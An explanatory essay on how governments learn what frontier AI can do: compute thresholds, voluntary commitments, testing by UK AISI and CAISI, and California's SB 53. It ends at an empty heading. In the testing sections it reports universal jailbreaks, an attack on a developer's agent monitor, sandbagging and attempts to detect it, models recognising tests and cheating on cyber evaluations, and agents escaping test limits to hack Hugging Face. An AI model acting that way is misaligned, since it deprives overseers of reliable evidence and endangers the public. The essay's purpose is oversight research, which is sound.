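# Balancing innovation and protection in AI policy: how governments learn what frontier AI can do

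## What regulators do not know, and why acting early and acting late both have a cost

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and official practices that governments use to oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. Officials want to prevent severe harm, such as AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while keeping the models' benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work. To weigh the harms against the benefits, they need facts about particular models, and they depend on the companies that build the models for most of those facts.

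*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, bases its definition of frontier models on "foundation models", which take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can power many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. In March 2025 the report's examples included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. By December 2026 the same two companies had reached Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A model's developer is the company that trains it, as distinct from the many firms that build products on it. Each law sets its own criteria for which developers and models it covers.

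### What only the developer knows

The information gap is the difference between what a developer and a regulator know about the developer's models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up during training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves.

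The gap in regulators' knowledge is widest for models that nobody outside the developer has used. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before it receives any further training. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data". 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that three points at the end of the curve stood for unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above the best one on sale. The public got its first look at all three models because Anthropic chose to publish the chart.

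Regulators also know little about how well AI companies' safeguards work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave two government testing bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request, and the companies fixed the vulnerabilities. All of this testing depended on the companies agreeing to give outsiders access.

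Regulators also lack a record of what has gone wrong and of how a company uses models in its own work. This internal deployment often begins before release or happens without any release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it with a product on the market. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors look for its faults, so officials hear about some problems even if the developer doesn't want them to. A model used inside the company produces no such signals. It may also be riskier, because staff sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before and during testing.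 Anthropic acknowledges the general point in the summary of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026): "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because training details are trade secrets and a full description of a safeguard would help people get around it. But even a regulator with every file a developer has would still lack some facts, because developers don't know everything about their own models. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

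### Too early and too late

Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in technology and the rule that addresses it. The European Union's AI Act is a clear example. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the law.

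Acting early can have a chilling effect, where people drop useful work, delay it or move it abroad because of a rule or the fear of one. This loss is harder to see than the harm people suffer when a rule comes too late, because nobody misses a product that was never started.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described both costs in *The social control of technology* (1980) and called the problem the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, society could steer it easily but does not know what effects it will have. Later the effects are plain, but the technology is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is extremely difficult to control (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018, a policy blog). Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and argues that the question for a new technology is almost always when to regulate it, rather than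 whether to.

Regulators have controlled some new technologies well, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that all such control is hopeless. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, finds that they have succeeded where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, a regulator can know what a new engine's exhaust does without understanding the engine. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are hard to foresee but a small number of competent operators run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The hard cases include "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well. But frontier AI resembles aviation in having few operators, since only a few companies can train a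 frontier model, so a regulator knows whom to ask.

Legal scholars raise a separate concern, the "pacing problem". Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, observed that technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. He later summarized the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Collingridge's dilemma calls for a different remedy. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because it would still lack the knowledge it needed to make a decision.

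Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and acting late the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

How much that exposure matters depends on what can be undone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, should they want to. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods, and concludes that governments should act soon to keep their options open. The argument is sound but incomplete, because rules can also be hard to reverse. In their California report,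 Bommasani and colleagues note that early choices in governance, like early choices in design, can shape everything that follows. If acting too early and acting too late are both hard to correct, the attractive measures are those that impose little burden, can be withdrawn and improve the next decision. Duties to inform meet these criteria better than licences or bans, and the California report accordingly recommends policy that generates evidence.

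Collingridge's dilemma is at its worst when nobody knows a technology's effects early on, but the think tank Demos Helsinki notes that the early consequences may be known "only by those closely involved in development work". This is partly true of frontier AI. Its developers already have some of the knowledge that regulators lack, and a government can try to get it from them, which is a further reason to start with information.

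### Who speaks, who hears and who checks

Governments have tried many ways to learn what frontier AI can do. These differ in who provides the information, whether it is made public or shared only with officials in confidence, and who verifies it.

| Channel | Who speaks | Who hears | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them | Developer | Public | Nobody, unless a law or contract brings in an outsider |
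| Transparency report: uses, limits and test results of one model at release | Developer | Public | Outside researchers, in part, once they can use the model |
| Confidential risk summary | Developer | Officials | Officials, if they can demand the underlying data |
| Incident report: notice of serious harm, a near miss or a model's escape from its limits | Usually the developer | Officials first | Officials, if they can investigate |
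| Pre-release testing | Government or other outside testers | Developer and officials; the public hears what they publish | The testers, within the access they get |
| External audit: whether a developer does what it says it does | Auditor | Depends on the law or contract | The auditor |
| Whistleblowing | Employee | Officials, sometimes the press | Officials |

Publication lets anyone compare a company's words with its conduct, but it limits what the company can safely disclose. Charnock and colleagues list the objections to publishing details about models in internal use. Competitors could learn of a new training run long before release, attackers could study the safeguards, and news that a company had shifted computing power to its own AI research might push rivals to do the same. They propose publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive detail only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

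That split solves the secrecy problem but makes the last column of the table more important, because the public can no longer do any of the checking. Kwon and Casper write that under the Californian and New York laws, officials receive summaries of risk assessments without the test data behind them, and neither law provides for independent verification. An agency that hears only from the companies it oversees may also come to serve them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify", but most of the channels above rely on trust without verification.

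### Counting training compute

A reporting law must first define who has to report. It usually does so with a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The sum is short. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards, six in all. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

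6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That figure is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. The same calculation gives 7.5 × 10²² operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches a European Commission example reported by PPC Land.

An official can also work out how many chips a training run needs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, the invented model above would need about 127,000 chip-weeks, or about 12,700 chips for ten weeks. It would need more in practice, because real chips do not run at full speed.

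Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the owner of the data centre can confirm it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so small firms mostly stay out of scope. In their scheme, crossing a compute threshold triggers notification and testing. The test results, rather than compute, then determine which precautions the model needs, because compute is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder one to the harm it might cause. The European rules partly follow this pattern. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must notify the Commission.

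A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. But training methods also improve, so a given capability takes fewer operations each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of between three and sixty a year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, or in seven months at the high end.

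This second error appeared in practice in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the count includes the later stages of training. Another user there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to exceed 10²⁶. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that figure in California as a starting point, but since June it had been proposing 10²⁵, which it expected to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

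He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing needs. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so regulators lack reliable information even about the number they are supposed to use to decide where to look.

### What a test is worth

A hypothetical example helps show how much expense or delay is justified to narrow the gap in regulators' knowledge. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. Permitting a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, restricting a safe one loses 10 units of benefit, and restricting a dangerous one loses nothing.

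A regulator without any test can either permit everything or restrict everything. Permitting everything leads to an average loss of 20 (20% of 100), while restricting everything leads to an average loss of 8 (80% of 10). Restriction is therefore the better choice, even though four out of five restrictions are needless.

A regulator could instead use a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and restrict only the models it flags. Averaged over all models tested, the dangerous ones the test misses cause a loss of 4 (20% × 20% × 100) and the safe ones wrongly held back add 0.8 (80% × 10% × 10), for a total of 4.8. That is 3.2 less per model than under blanket restriction, so 3.2 is the most it would be worth spending on the test for each model. The test also lets 76 models in 100 go ahead, while blanket restriction allows none.

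Suppose instead that the test catches only half of the dangerous models. Following it costs an average of 10.8 per model, which is worse than restricting every model without a test. Out of 100 models, this test passes 82, of which 10 are dangerous. Permitting those 82 would cost 1,000 and restricting them 720, so a careful regulator restricts even the models that pass. With these numbers, a test has to catch at least 64% of dangerous models before its results should change the regulator's decision.

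The result depends heavily on what a needless restriction costs. Let that figure rise from 10 to 40, as it might for a model that speeds up medical research:

| Policy | Average cost if a needless restriction costs 10 | Average cost if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict everything | 8 | 32 |
| Permit everything | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the test that catches 80% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Follow the test that catches 50% | 10.8 | 13.2 |

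Without a test, the regulator now permits everything. Even the weak test is worth following, because it reduces the loss from 20 to 13.2.

Testing is worth more if the people who worry most about lost innovation are right, though they often treat it as one more burden. The better test saves 12.8 per model in the right-hand column, where their premise holds, compared with 3.2 in the left. And where restriction sacrifices little, a developer that keeps good testers out gives a careful regulator every reason to hold back all its models, including the safe ones. People who worry most about catastrophe have reason to be wary of weak tests. Once they have persuaded a government that the danger is large and that caution sacrifices little, a weak test can leave the public worse off than no test if officials treat a pass as permission.

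Nobody knows these numbers. The catch rate is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how much access the developer gives the testers and on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the first case, a fall from 80% to 50% would turn a sensible release into a reckless one, and the test report could look the same at either rate.

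## Promises, compelled reports and testing agreements in Washington and London since 2023

In July 2023 no American law required AI developers to tell the government what a new model could do, so the White House asked them for promises. That October it added a legal duty to report, which lasted less than fifteen months. Britain and the United States also set up institutes that test models by agreement with the developers, and both still operate.

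### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the eight commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack the model in each major release to find dangerous abilities, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would look at weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment and whether a model could copy itself. The companies would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations and the safety tests they had run. They would also "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

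These commitments required less than they appeared to. A company could meet the one on sharing by joining or setting up a forum and engaging with governments "as appropriate", without giving officials any test results. The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not apply to a new model that merely equalled its rivals' best. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had also not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outsiders would test the final version.

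*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and the first seven signatories averaged 69%. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which joined in July 2024, to 83% for OpenAI.

All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government, because they signed agreements that let the institute test their models.

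A zero in this scoring means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company could have briefed officials in private. High scores can also mislead. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies advertise those anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They suggest that future signatories report publicly after six months on what they have done about each promise.

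International promises soon became more specific. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before and after release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. They also promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company would choose its own levels, although 27 countries and the European Union recognised at Seoul that governments had a role in setting them.

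### A duty to report, and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to compel what the White House had so far requested. It applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what these companies had to report:

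- current and planned training, and the security around it;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety or on national security.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

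The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge, therefore had to present AI safety largely as a question of military supply. It argued that the armed forces would rely on equipment containing these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to hack. It said the government also needed to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. This argument works well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would have been a poor basis for questions about a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health.

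A company had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for reporting a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Officials would thus have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model within about a month, even if nobody had announced a plan to do so.

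On 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It collected answers, but the Defense Production Act makes them confidential, so the public has never learned what they contained.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make reporting quarterly. A company would email a notice by the 15th of January, April, July or October if it planned a reportable training run or cluster in the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. Advance notice was the most useful part of the design because it would have given officials up to six months to prepare for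 a model, while a report at release gives them no time to prepare.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that complying would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time, which is very little for a firm that can afford such a training run. The estimate may have been low, however, because the proposal did not limit the questions to the listed topics.

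Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the rule's use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The bureau's own analysis gives the objection some support. In it, the bureau conceded that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would at first have revealed companies' plans but little about existing models. The bureau expected the rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced. But a capable model can stay below a fixed threshold, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did, according to the disclosure by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. Commerce could have lowered the threshold, since the order required it to update the thresholds when necessary. The bureau defended the reports as "vital for ensuring these technologies meet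 stringent standards for safety and reliability".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the bureau had finished the rule, which never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024.

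The Defense Production Act allowed the government to ask AI companies for this information, but only the order required it to ask. After the revocation, officials still had the legal power but no instruction to use it. If the bureau had finished its rule, a new administration would normally have had to publish a proposal to repeal it, take comments and give reasons that could survive in court. Repealing a statute would have required Congress. An order can be issued and revoked without these delays. The government was collecting answers within three months, and revoking the order was enough to end the programme.

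A reporting duty that is easy to withdraw has an advantage only if officials review what they have learned before deciding whether to keep it. The new administration repealed this one after a single survey, before there were later reports to compare and without any published account of whether the answers had been useful. The promises of July 2023 were more durable in one respect, because, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid them when the order was revoked.

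### How the institutes get a model to test

Britain set up UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the US Department of Commerce. Both bodies negotiate to obtain models.

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The American and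 British governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and by the end of that year they had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

These agreements survived the change of president that ended the reporting duty, probably because developers benefit from them too. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private firms lack, and they tell developers about the faults they find.

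The version of the model that testers receive limits what they can learn. If its safeguards are on, testers may not be able to tell whether a model that refuses a task lacks the ability or is blocked from using it. With the safeguards off, they can measure the ability itself, which is what someone who stole or jailbroke the model would get. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

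Information about training is a weaker point. It would help testers judge, for example, whether a model had worked out an answer or had already seen it in its training data. NIST's announcement refers to "information-sharing" in general terms and lists no training records that a developer must hand over. Outside evaluators commonly get limited technical information and limited time.

Officials also learn far more than the public does. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until December 2025 the institute shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The institute says this is because the results often contain sensitive material. It has since become more open, and in 2026 it published findings on named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also tests models whose weights anyone can download, which it can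 do without the developer's permission.

### What happens during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its testing procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. It first picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It then maps a path to harm, such as the steps by which coding skill might lead to an attack on a power grid, and designs tiered tests for the abilities that path requires.

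| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored efforts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. This saves time, but a danger that the light tier misses never reaches the careful one. If each of two tiers catches 80% of the dangerous models it examines, and officials act only when both tiers flag a model, together they catch 64%. The institute lists how far quick tests can stand in for slow ones as an open question.

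Within each tier, testers try to get the model's best possible performance, a process they call elicitation. They reword the prompts, train the model further, break its safeguards or build "scaffolding" around it, which is software that lets it browse the web, run code and try again after a mistake. They practise on one set of tasks and score the model on another, so that the score does not merely reflect tuning to the practice tasks. Human experts mark some of the answers. An AI grader marks the rest by following instructions that experts wrote, and the institute checks its marks against human ones. Finally, the testers compare the scores with those of people or earlier models, because a score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing, for example, that specialists with doctorates get 40%.

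### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together two years of tests on more than 30 models. In early 2024 models completed about 10% of the cybersecurity tasks that an apprentice could do, and by late 2025 the best models completed 50%. People without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. On simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that success on these tasks does not guarantee success in real conditions.

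The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it examined. One model took 10 minutes to jailbreak with a method that was already public. A second, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. Basic techniques still worked on other recent systems, and more capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. No developer could have produced this comparison alone, because it required the same attackers to test several companies' products. The institute didn't name the models, so customers did not learn whose safeguards were weak, though officials may have.

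The findings soon went out of date. In December 2025, models could often complete the easiest early stage of a realistic cyberattack simulation but usually failed at the stages that followed. By spring 2026, the institute had seen two models, the second being GPT-5.5, complete such a simulation from start to finish.

Some of the earlier results were also too low, mainly because of how the tests were run. An AI agent uses computing power to plan, try things and correct its mistakes, and testers usually cap that use, measured in tokens, to save time and money. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of raising the cap on each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity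 tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

The cap also made progress look slower. Over the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones, so a fixed cap understated the frontier by more with each release. It also hid models' ability to do the hardest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. One of the institute's attack simulations would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

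On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. Tests that capped computing were therefore most likely to understate ability in cybersecurity, one of the fields that worry governments most. A rule triggered by a score on such a test would have taken effect late.

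The institute now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from small ones. It needs these predictions because a cap of 50 million tokens allows 20 times as much spending per attempt as the old cap, and a testing body has to pay that across hundreds of tasks and several models. A hostile state might willingly pay it for a single valuable target.

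### The objections, and how the institutes answer them

Critics of testing by agreement point out that the developer sets many of the terms. It decides whether to offer a model, how early, and with which safeguards removed. An institute that annoyed a developer could get less access to the next model, which gives it a reason to be tactful. UK AISI replies that independent testers choose which risks to examine and have no commercial interest in the result. It also presents cooperation as a strength, because developers can fix the problems it finds. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible stated that the institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Narayan, 2026). This is good evidence that the access is worth having, but it does not show whether developers withhold the models or details that would embarrass them most.

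The objection that the institutes' own results support most clearly is that testers have too little time. UK AISI says that delivering rigorous tests to tight timelines before a release is a key challenge, and offers the tiers as its answer. Yet when its staff spent two weeks, the time planned for the whole standard tier, improving the scaffolding around one leading model, the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The trends report therefore acknowledges that the institute may generally underestimate what models can do.

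A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted during its tests. It has tried to detect sandbagging with monitors that read what a model writes and probes that read its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models. Both became less accurate on a larger model with a complicated task, possibly because an honest mistake can look much like a deliberate one. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which only the developer can grant for most frontier models.

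Evidence from 2026 makes this objection harder to dismiss. In April the institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. A model that can do this can tell that it is being tested. In July the institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging and tight budgets make it look less capable, and testers cannot assume that these errors cancel out. The institute's main remedy is to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score, and it has built software to help.

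UK AISI has never offered its tests as proof that a model is safe, and wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for that. A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but testers may find nothing because they lacked time, budget or access.

### Where the two institutes stood in late 2026

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Research body inside a government department | Part of NIST; role assigned by the commerce secretary |
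| Developers with agreements or partnerships | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Testing record | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. The same package included a new government laboratory for AI and biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the British government will still be accepting a large benefit from two companies whose models it tests, and such dependence can lead to regulatory capture.

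CAISI is in a similar position to the old reporting duty because a later commerce secretary could redefine its role without asking Congress. The renegotiated agreements show that its terms can change with the administration. UK AISI's money and reputation protect it somewhat better, but a government could close or redirect it without an Act of Parliament.

British legislators have begun to question UK AISI's accountability and powers. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and that, almost two months later, the meeting was still unconfirmed. The same month, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether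 developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In March the government had told Parliament that it would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. UK AISI is supposed to supply much of that evidence, but without a statute it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

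## California's transparency law and its versions in New York and Illinois

While the UK and US governments rely on agreements with developers, California has made some disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act was the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. All three require much less than the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024.

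### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing, as well as expensive fine-tuned versions of them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, the bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have required owners of computing clusters to check who their customers were, and given duties to outside auditors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts liability for developers among the bill's most controversial provisions.

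Critics thought these provisions would discourage companies from publishing model weights, which lets anyone run and modify a model. A developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines or see what others have trained them to do. If the law might hold a developer responsible for those copies, its safest course is to keep the weights private. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that this would hurt universities and small firms most, even if the bill did not regulate them directly, because they build on models that larger companies give away.

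The bill's defenders replied that the final version required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, and that the $100 million minimum kept start-ups and universities out of scope. Many of the safety duties also resembled what leading companies had promised at the Seoul summit. The reply answered the objection to shutdown better than the objection to liability, because a developer that published its weights would still have had to worry about cheaply modified copies. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, and the negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

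Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Companies had complained that the bill's requirements were too strict for the models it covered, but Newsom mainly doubted that it covered the right models. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

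### From "trust but verify" to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, co-led by Li. Its final report, the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025 and proposed the "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own ways of managing risk, since they know most about their models, and would disclose the evidence that these worked. Outsiders would then check that evidence. The report recommended independent evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers.

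The National Law Review noted that the report found much of the industry's existing transparency to be performative and limited by "systemic opacity in key areas". It also pointed out that the report describes AI systems that deceived people and tried to disable oversight, which raises doubts about whether anyone can verify that such systems are safe. This is a serious problem for tests of a model's behaviour, but it matters less for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, because an outsider can establish that from the company's records.

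Wiener rewrote his existing bill, SB 53, to put the recommendations into law. According to CSIS, the July 2025 draft required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final text requires them only to disclose how much they used any. The legislature dropped the main form of verification while keeping most of the "trust". An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

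Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a way to "both boost innovation and protect public safety" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). To support innovation, the act sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers cheaper computing power. That part takes effect only if the state budgets money for it.

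### Who the law covers

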